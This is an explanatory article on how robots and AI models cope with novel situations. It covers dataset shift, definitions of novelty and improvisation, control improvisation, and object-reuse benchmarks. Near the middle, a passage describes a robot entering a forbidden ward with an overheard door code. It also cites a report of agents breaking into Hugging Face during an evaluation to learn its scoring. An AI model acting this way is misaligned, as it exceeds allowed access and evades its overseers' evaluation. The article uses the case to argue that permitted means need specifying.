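# How AI systems adapt to novel situations: improvisation, generalisation, social norms and drift

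## What makes a situation novel

Robots and conversational agents learn much of their behaviour from a finite set of examples. In use, they keep meeting situations that no example showed, such as when a hospital rebuilds a ward, staff change their habits, or a visitor does something that no engineer thought of. Machine learning researchers long set this problem aside. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe the classical approach as a closed-world assumption, under which a system in use meets nothing that its training did not cover. Researchers who study novelty drop that assumption and examine how a system behaves outside its examples, whether it can detect that it is outside them, and what it can do next.

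Suppose a company builds a robot to carry linen, meals and medicines between hospital wards. The robot is a wheeled cabinet with cameras, a microphone and one arm. Its engineers train it on recordings from hospitals in one city. A hospital in another country, where people speak the same language, then buys several. The building is different, the staff ask for different things, and people there have different ideas about how a machine should behave in a corridor.

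### The policy and its training distribution

The robot chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The policy is usually a trained neural network. In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) write a policy as π(a | h, c), the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and earlier actions, and a context c such as a spoken instruction or a picture of the goal. The history matters because the robot cannot directly observe the true state of the hospital. Its cameras show a curtain but not the patient behind it, so two different situations can produce the same input.

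Engineers can obtain such a policy by imitation learning, in which they record people operating the robot and adjust the network until it gives a high probability to the actions those people chose. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that the training examples came from, together with how often each occurs. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Engineers choose how rare it must be, usually by setting a threshold.

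The robot's own behaviour also affects which situations it encounters. In Mehta and colleagues' formulation, the policy, the environment and the sensors together determine what happens. If the robot drives a little closer to the wall than the people who steered it during recording, it will encounter opening doors more often than they did.

Many current robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "take the tray to the ward" and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned to relate pictures to words by training on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recorded robot movements.

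### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe the robot's move abroad as a change in a probability distribution. Let x stand for what the system observes and y for the correct answer, which for the robot is the right response. The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. They wrote the paper partly to standardise the vocabulary, after finding contradictory definitions of the same term. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution changes and which stays fixed.

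*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The new hospital has glossy floors under bright strip lights, so the camera images contain reflections that the training images lacked. The right response has not changed, since the robot should still stop for a bed and drive over the reflection of one. But the policy may not have learned that rule well for inputs that were rare in training. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an artificial case in which the training inputs form two clusters, centred on −2 and 2, and the correct answer flips at zero. In use, the clusters are centred on −1 and 1. The rule is the same, but far more inputs now fall near zero, where training examples were scarce.

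*Label shift*, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Staff in the first city asked for linen and medicines equally often. In the new hospital, four in five requests are for medicines, though people phrase each kind of request as before. Suppose the microphone catches a fragment of speech that is twice as likely when the speaker wants linen as when they want medicines. In the first city, linen is the better guess, with a probability of two thirds. In the new hospital, medicines are the better guess, also with a probability of two thirds, because 0.8 × 1 is twice 0.2 × 2. Engineers who know the new proportions can correct for the shift by arithmetic, without new recordings.

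*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), in the standard case with P(x) unchanged, so the inputs look the same but the right response to them differs. (Label shift also changed P(y|x) in the linen example, but only through the frequencies. In concept shift, the link between input and answer itself changes.) Suppose the robot meets a nurse in a corridor. In the training hospitals, the right way to yield was to keep to one side and roll on slowly, but staff in the new hospital expect a machine to stop against the wall until the person has passed. The camera images could be identical to those from the first city, and the trained response would still be wrong. Milder cases are common. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States.

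Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this is because the change happens outside the learning procedure, and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which a yes-or-no task keeps the same inputs but the probabilities of the answers are reversed, so success on the old task guarantees failure on the new one. A monitor that compares incoming images with training images would not detect such a change.

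Much depends, though, on what x includes. If the policy's context named the country, and the training recordings came from several countries, the two corridor encounters would be different inputs, each with its own right answer. The reversal may seem unlearnable only because x omits the country.

A robot that is moved abroad meets new lighting, new requests and new manners together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought cases in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change were rare, and considered them impossible to solve. The claim of rarity does not fit robots or large models. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real deployments seldom involve one clean shift at a time. It is a position paper that favours systems that consult outside tools and sources, but it is hard to dispute its premise that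 adjusting a model can add only information contained in the data used to adjust it. Recordings from the first city don't show how people abroad like a robot to pass them, so someone has to supply that information or the robot has to learn it there.

### Novel relative to what?

Liu and colleagues write that "novelty is an agent-specific concept", and an object new to one system may be familiar to another. *NovPhy* (2023) reports a definition from SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, that also depends on the agent: a novel situation violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. A robot in service gets such assumptions from its training data, its designers' specification and whatever it has stored since it started work, and these sources often conflict.

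A few recordings from the first city happen to show an unsteady patient gripping the robot's handle for support, so the training data cover this situation, but nobody wrote a requirement for it. The specification does require the robot to clear the corridor and stop when a fire alarm sounds, but no recording contains an alarm. More recordings would help with the alarm, but for the patient, the designers must first decide what the robot should do.

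Designers cannot close every gap of this kind beforehand. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that autonomous systems deal with people in ways that designers can hardly anticipate in full. Even a written rule may not make clear what it covers. They cite the British Highway Code rule that a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Human drivers learn what that means from an instructor and a lot of practice.

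What counts as novel also changes as a system's memory grows during use. Liu and colleagues describe a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it meets a guest it doesn't recognise, it asks his name, takes several pictures and learns to recognise him. He is no longer novel at their next meeting, although the original training data have not changed. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, also distinguish what an agent has experienced from what it remembers. They measure novelty in the world against a complete record of past states, which they place outside the agent because agents rarely store all their inputs. If the delivery robot discards its logs each morning, it may treat the same floor-polishing machine as novel every night.

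Training can have several stages, and Wang and colleagues define OOD separately for each, so an input may be familiar from pretraining but new to the later, narrower training. The training data for the robot's VLA may include thousands of web pictures of drip stands but no recording of a robot steering round one. The robot could then name a drip stand correctly and still drive into its base.

Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent's own reaction, and name the cases where one occurs without another. Fresh wax that makes the wheels slip without changing the camera image is an imperceptible novelty. A smeared lens that makes a well-known corridor look strange produces a faux novelty. If the policy classifies an unfamiliar machine as a meal trolley and continues as before, that is an ignored novelty, which may or may not do harm.

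Boult and colleagues tested how novelty affects performance in CartPole, a simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their program chose each push by simulating one step ahead, and they tested it in worlds whose physics differed from what the simulation assumed. Reasonable changes in gravity didn't affect its performance, even though its calculations used the wrong value. A steady sideways force made it perform worse, because the force changed which push was the right one. Although CartPole is a toy task, the distinction between how unfamiliar a situation is and how badly a system will handle it applies more widely.

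Something can be unusual without being unfamiliar. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a chief executive's salary is an outlier among a company's salaries, but a known one. A surprise is something improbable in its context, such as a patient's bed in the hospital kitchen, though the robot may have encountered many beds before.

### Measuring distance from a vast training set

Judging whether a situation is unlike the training data requires the data and a measure of similarity. Liu and colleagues' formula computes a novelty score for the new input against each known class and classifies the input as novel if the smallest score reaches a threshold. The result depends on how the score measures difference. Boult and colleagues warn that plain geometric distance depends on the units of measurement and takes no account of which differences matter for the task. For example, a corridor at night is far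 from the same corridor at noon when compared by pixels, although a robot should treat the two alike. The same comparison could miss a child crouching beside a trolley, because the child changes few pixels.

The other obstacle is access to the training data. Developers often disclose little about what a large model learned from. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders may have only summary statistics, an unrepresentative sample or nothing. Older tests avoided this problem because researchers trained a model on a fixed list of categories and then showed it categories from outside the list. According to *OODBench* (2026), this no longer works for vision-language models, because their loosely labelled web data have no fixed list of categories and nobody can verify that a category is absent.

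High scores on older tests have become ambiguous for the same reason. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that recent image models do very well on benchmarks of distorted pictures made when training datasets were smaller. The models may have become better at handling unfamiliar distortions, or they may have been trained on the same distortions from the web. The researchers designed six new types of distortion, meant to be rare even in web-scale data, and tested both models and people on them. The new pictures were hard for the models of the time, but the best models matched or beat the best people. This is decent evidence of real robustness, though the test will only provide such evidence while these distortions stay rare online.

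The same difficulty now arises in robotics. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence and acknowledges that even its developers find it "practically difficult" to determine which tasks their data had already covered. The recordings may include a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task, and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions one of the demonstrations on these grounds. The developers can usually confirm that they did not set out to collect data for a task, but this is a weaker form of novelty than the task being absent from the data.

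### Generalising, improvising, stopping and learning

In the new hospital, a folding screen of a kind the robot has never encountered stands across half the corridor. The robot may steer round it as it would round a bed. This is *generalisation*, success on a case absent from training without further learning, and the robot need not detect that anything is new. If the screen blocks the whole corridor and no prepared response fits, the robot might *improvise*, which means working out a course of action while acting, with the means at hand. It might, for example, push the screen aside with an empty linen crate. Improvising relies on generalisation, since the robot has to predict what a crate will do to a screen it has never pushed.

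Where a wrong guess could hurt someone, it is better for the robot to recognise that it cannot cope and stop or call a porter. This requires *OOD detection*, which means deciding during use whether the current situation lies outside the training distribution. The robot may also learn from the episode, so that the next screen is familiar. This is *online adaptation*, a change in behaviour during use in response to what the system encounters, and it usually depends on some signal that there was something to learn.

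The nurse in the corridor is a difficult case for this sequence because a robot can generalise in the ordinary sense, rolling smoothly past her without triggering its detector, and still be rude by local standards. It can learn this only from her reaction or a colleague's complaint. But learning from such reactions changes the policy that the engineers tested, and over months the changes can add up to *behavioural drift*, in which the system's responses to the same inputs are no longer those that anyone checked.

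## What it means for an AI system to improvise

The delivery robot improvises when it pushes a folding screen aside with an empty linen crate. Researchers in management, emergency response, theatre and construction robotics define improvisation in similar terms but stress different parts of it, so they would disagree about which systems improvise.

### Planning and acting at once

Moorman and Miner (1998), in *The convergence of planning and execution*, studied cases in product development where planning and execution move closer together in time until, in the limit, they happen simultaneously. They called this convergence improvisation. Marketing strategists, by contrast, often assume that a firm plans first and then acts. By Moorman and Miner's definition, improvisation is a matter of degree. A robot that stops in front of a screen and computes for ten minutes before it moves is hardly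 improvising, whereas one that revises each push as the screen begins to tip comes close to the limit.

Mendonça and Wallace (2007), in *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, studied people who may have to devise a procedure and use it at almost the same time. They expressed their theory as a computer program and showed how it improvises in an emergency. According to Carter, Papalexandri-Alexandri and Hoffman (2021), in *Lessons From Joint Improvisation Workshops for Musicians and Robotics Engineers*, the model holds facts about the world and rules for making decisions. It can compare a planned routine with other sequences of actions and find resources that can replace one another. In the hospital, such a program might find that a crate can do the job of a longer arm.

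An improviser also has to decide when to abandon the plan. Carter and colleagues give two reasons for doing so: time is short, or further reasoning is unlikely to produce a suitable action. In the research they summarise, people improvise most often when information arrives faster than they can process it, so they act on immediate cues instead of drawing together everything they know. Prior knowledge still improved the results. People can therefore prepare for situations in which they will have no ready response. Musicians, for example, prepare to improvise by repeatedly playing a theme and its variations, which teaches them a stock of melodies and ways to alter them.

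Researchers who study improvised theatre use a broader definition. In *Improbotics*, Mathewson and Mirowski (2018) adopt the phrase "real-time dynamic problem solving", which they credit to Johnson-Laird and Magerko. The problem is dynamic because the scene changes while the performer is still working on it. For example, another actor may say something that makes a planned reply no longer fit. But this definition does not require anything to be new. The CartPole program that Boult and colleagues tested also solves a dynamic problem in real time, and its designers built it for exactly that problem. In *Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response*, Mendonça, Hu and Gu (2007) define improvisation more narrowly as "serial and purposeful creativity, exercised under time constraint". This excludes the CartPole program, unless one considers its pushes creative, and also requires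 an improviser to have a goal.

### Learning and improvising on a building site

None of these definitions clearly separates improvising from applying what one has learned. Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026) try to do so in *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*. In their terms, learning handles variation within a known family of tasks, as when a robot that has learned to tie steel reinforcing bars adapts its grip to bars of another diameter. Improvisation begins where "neither prior demonstrations nor accumulated experience provide direct guidance". The distinction depends on the system's own history, as novelty does, so a robot that clears a second screen in the same way a week later may only be remembering. The word "direct" matters because an improvising system can still draw on experience. The robot has to know something about crates to use one at all, even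 if it has never learned this particular use for them.

Atibila and colleagues adapted an earlier scale of human-robot collaboration to grade construction robots by how far they can improvise. Level 4 involves building information modelling (BIM), which records a building's geometry and components in a digital model.

| Level | Division of work | Rating of the robot's improvisation |
|---|---|---|
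| 0. Manual work | People work without robots | None |
| 1. Human-controlled execution | A person steers the robot or programs its movements | 0% |
| 2. Adaptive manipulation | The robot corrects small errors using its sensors | 15% |
| 3. Imitation learning | The robot varies skills that people have demonstrated | 25% |
| 4. Human-in-the-loop BIM workflow | The robot compares the site with the digital model and proposes corrections for a person to approve | 45% |
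| 5. Cloud-based knowledge | The robot consults shared archives, other robots and large language models, and offers options | About 70% |
| 6. True collaborative improvisation | Robot and worker devise new solutions together | 85% (a target) |

The percentages are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements of any robot, on a scale where an experienced worker rates about 50%. The examples are more informative. A bricklaying robot at Level 2 can use laser feedback to shift a brick by a few millimetres, but it cannot change the laying pattern when the mortar is poor. A Level 3 robot blends the examples it has seen, and typically fails when the goal of a step changes, such as when parts have to go together in a different order. A Level 4 robot can propose such a change of order itself if an earlier part is out of place.

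Atibila and colleagues reviewed 214 articles published between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that research concentrates on the lower levels. They do not give the number of articles at each level, so the size of the imbalance is unclear. They treat Level 5 as the current frontier and Level 6 as an aspiration. Several technical problems make Level 6 hard to reach. A person still has to check a language model's plan against what the robot can physically do on the site. Worker and robot exchange questions and answers but don't develop an idea together, and most of the robot's proposals recombine known elements. The review also found that studies of human builders look at how people consult one another, while roboticists mostly study the abilities of a single robot. A Level 6 system would have to combine work on interfaces, explanation, reasoning and trust, but researchers pursue these separately.

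The high rating for Level 5 is hard to reconcile with the definition. Suppose a robot meets an unfamiliar gap between two panels and retrieves another site's solution to a similar gap. It then has fairly direct guidance from experience, although the experience is another robot's. Atibila and colleagues themselves describe improvisation at this level as retrieval, analogy and recombination. A larger archive makes the robot more capable, but it also leaves fewer situations in which the robot has to improvise.

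### Five hard cases

Together, the definitions suggest four conditions for improvisation. An improviser has no ready response, works out what to do while acting or under pressure to act, uses the means available, and keeps to some goal or constraint. Some difficult cases show where these conditions need revising.

Suppose first that the delivery robot's controller is an enormous table that lists an action for every combination of sensor readings, and that one row makes the robot push the crate against the screen. The robot is not improvising when it does this, although it looks just like improvisation to someone in the corridor. The response was in the table before the robot left its dock, even if no engineer ever read that row.

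This verdict does not rule out every trained policy. A neural network with fixed weights also assigns a response, or a probability for each response, to every input in advance, but it can arrive at that response differently. A policy that in some way predicts what a crate will do to a screen should also cope with neighbouring cases. If the screen has a weighted base, the robot should push lower down or give up, and if the crate is full, it should look for something else. If a table covers one case only by coincidence, there is no reason to expect a sensible action in the next. A single success is therefore weak evidence of improvisation. Testers have to vary the situation and know roughly what the training data contained, which is also a difficulty for benchmarks of unusual tool use.

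A robot that sends random commands to its motors might also knock the crate into the screen and open a path, but only by luck, since it would have sent the same commands if the corridor had been clear. It still appears to meet all four conditions: it had no ready response, acted at once, used what was there and ended up where it was supposed to go. The fourth condition therefore has to concern how the system selects its actions as well as how things turn out, which is what "purposeful" adds in the formula of Mendonça and colleagues. Chance can still play a part, as when a robot tries several pushes at random, detects that one of them shifts the screen and repeats that push because it serves the robot's goal.

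A more cautious robot stops in front of the screen, plays a recorded apology and calls a porter. Its engineers never thought of folding screens, but they scripted a response to anything the robot fails to recognise, so it is not improvising. In a hospital, a scripted response may well be preferable. But some fallbacks are only partly scripted. A robot instructed to move somewhere safe and wait still has to find a safe place in a corridor full of beds, and it may have to improvise to get there.

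If a porter talks the robot through the task, telling it to pick up the crate, hold it low and push the left edge of the screen, the porter works out the plan and is therefore the one improvising. The robot generalises from familiar instructions to a new combination of them. The developers of π0.7 coach their robots through unfamiliar tasks in a similar way. Builders often divide the work like this too. In research that Atibila and colleagues cite, forepersons devised new plans when something went wrong and their crews carried them out.

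Whether the robot is improvising depends on how much the instruction leaves open. If the porter says only "get that thing out of the way", the robot has to work out most of the task itself. Mathewson and Mirowski divided the task further in their stage shows, where some actors spoke lines they received through headphones. Either another performer typed the lines or a chatbot generated them, with a person choosing from up to four of its suggestions. These actors did not choose their words, but they were improvising in that they had to find the emotion, intonation and movement to make the words fit the scene.

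One could instead credit the team, as Atibila and colleagues do when they treat abilities as shared by workers and robots. This makes sense on a building site where the two work side by side, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to know how the robot will behave at night, when no porter is around.

The last robot gets past the screen by going through a ward that it has orders not to enter, using a door code it overheard. It had no ready response, worked quickly, used what it had and reached its goal, but it violated a constraint. This was improvisation, though an unwelcome kind, if improvisers need only a goal, but not if they must also respect constraints. The broader definition is more useful because the same ability to find an unplanned route can lead a robot to the crate or to the forbidden door, and excluding the door would make the ability sound safer than it is. *Brief independent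 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the research organisation METR (August 2026), reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber-security evaluation in July 2026, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Designers have to specify which means a system may use, since "the means at hand" includes whatever the system can reach.

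### Control improvisation

In *Control Improvisation*, the computer scientists Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) defined part of this idea precisely, starting from programs that make up variations on a jazz melody. Such a program should follow the conventions of the style, stay recognisably close to the melody without copying it, and play something different on different runs. Similar requirements apply to a security robot, which should avoid obstacles and stay near its usual route without letting an intruder predict where it will be.

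In this framework a behaviour is a word w, meaning a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The designer supplies a hard specification, which every word must satisfy, and a soft specification, which describes the preferred words. Let I be the set of words of permitted length that satisfy the hard specification, and let A be the set of words in I that also satisfy the soft one. Fremont and colleagues call the members of I "improvisations" and the members of A "admissible" improvisations. An improviser is a randomised program that generates words with probabilities D(w) such that:

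Pr[w ∈ I] = 1

Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε

D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

The program must always satisfy the hard constraint, but it may violate the soft constraint with a probability of at most ε. The third condition caps the probability of any word at ρ, which forces the program to vary its output. The full definition also sets a minimum probability λ for each word, which can be set to zero when it isn't needed. The minimum is useful in applications such as software testing, where every possible input should have some chance of appearing. An observer who watches the robot for one night can see whether it broke the hard constraint, but not whether it satisfies the soft constraint or the cap, because these are properties of the whole distribution.

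Consider a patrol robot that divides the night into four time slots. In each slot it either patrols (a) or sits on its charging dock (b). It must never dock for two slots in a row, and its owner prefers it to be on patrol in the last slot. Eight words avoid the sequence bb:

aaaa, aaba, abaa, baaa, baba, aaab, abab, baab

The first five end in a, so I has eight members and A has five. Let ε = 0.25 and ρ = 0.2. The robot must then end the night on patrol with probability at least 0.75, and no schedule may have a probability above 0.2.

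A uniform choice gives each word a probability of 1/8, or 0.125, which is below the cap, but it fails because the robot ends on patrol with a probability of only 5/8, or 0.625. Always choosing aaaa would satisfy both specifications but break the cap. A weighted choice succeeds if the program gives each of the five preferred words a probability of 0.15 and each of the other three 1/12. The preferred words then have a total probability of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, the others have 3 × 1/12 = 0.25, and no word has a probability above 0.2.

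The designer can find out whether any solution exists by counting words. Fremont and colleagues prove that, when λ is zero, an improviser exists exactly when:

|I| ≥ 1/ρ and |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ

If no word may have a probability above ρ, the words in I can have a total probability of at most ρ|I|, so ρ|I| must be at least 1. Similarly, ρ|A| must be at least 1 − ε. In the example, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, so I must contain at least 5 words and A at least 3.75; they contain 8 and 5. If the owner lowered ρ to 0.1, the eight words could have a total probability of only 0.8, so the problem would have no solution. The lowest cap that works with ε = 0.25 is 0.15, and the weighted choice achieves it. If the owner insisted on a patrol in the last slot every night, ε would be 0, and with ρ = 0.2 the only solution would give each of the five preferred words a probability of exactly 0.2.

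Longer schedules produce far too many words to list. Fremont and colleagues give efficient algorithms for specifications written as deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a word one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. They prove that the problem is very hard to solve exactly for several other kinds of specification.

A robot with varied schedules can still be predictable in the way that matters to a burglar. One interested only in the last slot knows that the patrol robot will be out three nights in four. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a starker case, in which a robot can go through a large room by a million paths or through a smaller room by a thousand. If all the paths are equally likely, it enters the large room about 99.9% of the time. Gittis and colleagues therefore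 label each path, for example by the room it passes through, and require variety among the labels as well as among the paths. They also replace the yes-or-no preference with a limit on expected cost, so that a designer can calculate how much longer the average patrol must take for a given amount of variety.

So far the robot has chosen the whole word by itself. In Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, it takes turns with an adversary, and each adds one symbol at a time. The robot's strategy σ gives the probability of each next symbol in light of all the symbols so far, and τ is the adversary's strategy. The earlier constraints must now hold against every possible τ:

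P_σ,τ(I) = 1

P_σ,τ(A) ≥ 1 − ε

P_σ,τ(π) ≤ ρ for every complete sequence π in I

This is much more demanding. Suppose a dispatcher in the patrol example decides the second and fourth slots, and the robot decides the first and third. If the robot docks in the first slot, the dispatcher may dock it again in the second and break the hard constraint. The same can happen in the third and fourth slots, so the robot has to choose patrol both times and cannot vary its schedule. The dispatcher can also make every night end on the dock. The problem then has no solution, even though eight acceptable words still exist.

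Fremont and Seshia measure this loss of freedom by the *width* of a set of words, which is the number of words in the set that the robot can keep possible whatever the adversary does. In the dispatcher's game, I has a width of 1 and A has a width of 0, but a cap of 0.2 requires I to have a width of at least 5. Many games allow greater widths. The researchers simulated a drone that had to visit four places on a seven-by-seven grid within 30 moves while avoiding a second, possibly hostile drone, which they assumed could not enter five of the squares. They also required a probability of at least 3/4 that the drone would visit none of the four places twice. Their algorithm found a strategy under which no sequence of moves has a probability above 2.2 × 10⁻¹².

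### Constrained variety and the unforeseen

In both versions, the designer lists the possible actions and writes the constraints before the robot starts. The adversary's choices may be unpredictable, but they come from the same list. If a folding screen blocks the patrol robot's path and its alphabet contains only "patrol" and "dock", no improviser can generate a word that stands for pushing the screen aside. One can therefore object that control improvisation covers variety within fixed limits but leaves out the response to the unforeseen, which the construction taxonomy treats as central to improvisation. Fremont and Seshia note that a robot may have to plan again when its assumptions about the environment become invalid, but the problem they solve does not include working out better assumptions.

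The framework also requires randomness, but a system can improvise without it. The delivery robot would still have improvised even if it would always choose the same push in exactly the same circumstances.

The emphasis on randomness may reflect how people think about machines. Carter and colleagues held a one-day workshop for 16 people, a mix of professional musicians and students of music, engineering, computing and design. When the participants discussed human improvisers, the main themes were spontaneity, adaptability, learning and an inner voice. When they discussed AI and robots, the themes were randomness, assistance and data. This suggests a habit of thought, but a single small workshop cannot show how common it is. A robot facing an unexpected obstacle, however, needs the adaptability that the participants associated with people. Hu (2025), in *On Improvisation and Open-Endedness*,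 argues more broadly that most machine creation remains "closed-ended" because it comes from fixed rules, fixed objectives or models trained on past human data.

Defenders of the formalism can reply that constraints separate improvisation from noise. The robot with random motor commands had unlimited variety but was not improvising. Accounts of human improvisation support this reply. In *The spur of the moment*, Torrance and Schumann (2018) compare a jazz solo to a path that someone makes by walking. The path does not exist beforehand, but the walker's surroundings, history and skills shape it. The six expert improvisers from music and dance whom Hu interviewed also described a balance between structure and surprise.

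This establishes that improvisers need constraints, but not that all the constraints must be complete before they begin. Torrance and Schumann retell the pianist Herbie Hancock's story of playing a chord behind Miles Davis that Hancock thought was plainly wrong. Davis paused for a second, then played notes that made it right. The music still had to make sense, but Davis gave the chord a new context in which it did.

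Hospitals have constraints of both kinds. Designers can prohibit contact with a patient's drip in advance, but whether the robot may push a folding screen depends on why the screen is there. If it gives a patient privacy, the robot should leave it alone. The methods of control improvisation seem best suited to constraints that can be set in advance, as a limit on a system that finds new actions by other means. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, a cap on speed or contact force applies even to actions that nobody has thought of.

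### Improvisation in social robots

For a robot that talks with people, much of what is unforeseen is what they say and do next. Williams argues in *Improvising Interaction* that improvisation is central to social robotics, not just one design technique among many. He builds on Pelletier's analysis of the skills involved in applied improvisation, the use of theatre exercises in fields such as teaching and therapy. In Pelletier's account, the improviser first notices what others are doing, then responds quickly to what they offer instead of keeping to a plan, and finally makes the response clear through gaze, voice, gesture and movement.

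Suppose a visitor asks the delivery robot where the lift is, then glances anxiously at a ward door. A robot that misses the glance gives directions and drives off. One that notices it but takes ten seconds to respond will find the visitor gone, and one that answers promptly while facing the wall may leave the visitor unsure whom it is addressing. Williams concludes that a robot needs these skills for its interactions to be spontaneous rather than scripted, which he considers the aim of social robotics.

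The argument is persuasive for unscripted encounters, but many useful encounters follow a script. A robot that only hands over linen and says good morning can manage with a few prepared phrases. Williams also grants that the three skills are not sufficient. Human improvisers already speak grammatically, have common sense and know the norms of their culture, and he treats such knowledge as a base for a robot's improvisational skills. Without it, an attentive, quick and expressive robot could still offend the nurse in the corridor. His view makes norms a prerequisite of the encounter, although some researchers hold that people improvise the norms as well.

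Williams tried the approach in a university class of 47 engineering students with no experience of improvised theatre. Members of a theatre troupe led them through listening and reaction games, and the students then used improvisation to design interactions for a robot. The case study is about how people learn to design robots, and it does not test whether a robot with the three skills interacts better than one without them.

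## Using familiar objects in new ways

A robot that pushes a folding screen aside with a linen crate is using the crate for something it was not made for. This kind of improvisation is easier to measure than most because a tester can list the objects within reach, set a goal and check whether a proposed use would work. A robot's reply to an anxious visitor cannot be checked this way.

An *affordance* is an action that an object's physical properties make possible. A crate can be carried, and because it is wide and rigid, it can also be pushed. Affordances also depend on the user, since a crate that a porter lifts easily may be too heavy for a robot's arm. People often overlook an affordance because they think only of the object's usual use. Psychologists call this *functional fixedness* and have studied it since at least the 1940s.

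### Planners that run out of actions

A classical planning program receives a goal, a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot in a room of nine squares, with a box in front of the exit. The robot can move and can push the box onto an empty square, so it can get out. But suppose it must also leave the lights off, which requires something to hold down a switch. No action on the robot's list puts anything on the switch, so a classical planner reports failure. The robot could succeed if it discovered that it could push the box onto the switch.

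Gizzi and colleagues call states and actions "concepts" and write C for the set of concepts that the agent starts with. They define creative problem solving as a process f that produces a new set

C′ = f(C)

which contains at least one concept missing from C and makes the goal reachable. The definition leaves open how f finds a useful new action. Trying things at random might work in a room of nine squares, but it would take far too long in a hospital.

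*An Architecture for Analogy-based plan improvisation* (Vattam, 2003) describes a woman who wants to remove mineral deposits from a kitchen tap. Household cleaner fails, vinegar helps only a little, and she has no sandpaper. Then she remembers the pumice stone she uses on dry skin, and it scrapes the tap clean. Vattam's planner, CREAP, uses a similar kind of analogy in a simulated world. When a plan fails, it searches its memory for a comparable situation, matches the objects in the two situations and models a new action on the old one. If the action works, CREAP can store it for later. However, Vattam had to supply the memories himself, in a form that made the comparison possible.

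### The MacGyver problems

Language models have learned far more about everyday objects than anyone could enter by hand, so they might supply the knowledge that older planners lacked. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,683 written problems. GPT-4 drafted each problem, ruled out the obvious solution by giving an object an inconvenient property, and added objects that were probably useless. People checked the results and judged 1,306 of the problems solvable. Of these, 1,073 required an unconventional use of an object, such as using a wine bottle as a rolling pin.

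On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for most 2023 models. Much of GPT-4's shortfall came from unsolvable problems, because it usually proposed a solution anyway. It was slightly better than the average participant at finding solutions that worked, though its solutions were often inefficient. Tian and colleagues suspect that functional fixedness held people back. GPT-4 also made physical mistakes, such as proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks.

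Researchers still use such problems. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a broader test of creativity, includes one about a misaligned metal desk drawer. The available objects include a paint roller, a pair of pyjamas and an ice cube tray. Written answers are hard to mark automatically, and a model can name a sensible object without identifying what makes it suitable.

### From a key to an open box

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a test that separates the choice of object from the reason it works. For example, someone without a knife could open a sealed box with a key. The relevant part is the key's tip, which is thin, hard and rigid. These attributes give it the affordance of prying up a flap or cutting tape. The bow, the wide end that people hold, is just as rigid but too thick to get under the flap, so "use the key" is only part of the answer.

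In Qian and colleagues' notation, an object e has parts P(e), each part p has attributes A(p), and these attributes give rise to its affordances F(p):

e → P(e) → A(p) → F(p)

Each affordance consists of an action and any conditions on preparing the object, on the surroundings and on the thing the tool acts upon. For example, a piece of glass may need to be broken before it can cut, and it will cut only softer materials. Some attributes are permanent, while others change with the object's state. An empty vacuum bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

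The researchers used GPT-5.2 to build a knowledge base on this plan. It covers 3,816 objects from eight household scenes, with 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances. They marked each affordance as a normal use or an "emergency" one, and graded the emergency uses from 1 to 5 by how natural they would seem.

The researchers then worked backwards from affordances to about 14,000 tasks. For each task, they selected an affordance from the knowledge base and had GPT-5.2 write a story in which someone needs it, without naming the object or the use. A language model checked whether another part of the same object would do the job better, and if so, the researchers discarded the candidate. This model also compared the solution with other objects, so that the researchers could leave out any that would work better. Finally, they added three to twelve distractors, objects that should be worse choices.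 The model under test receives the story and a description of every object and part, and has to name one object, one part and a way of using it.

### The right object but the wrong part

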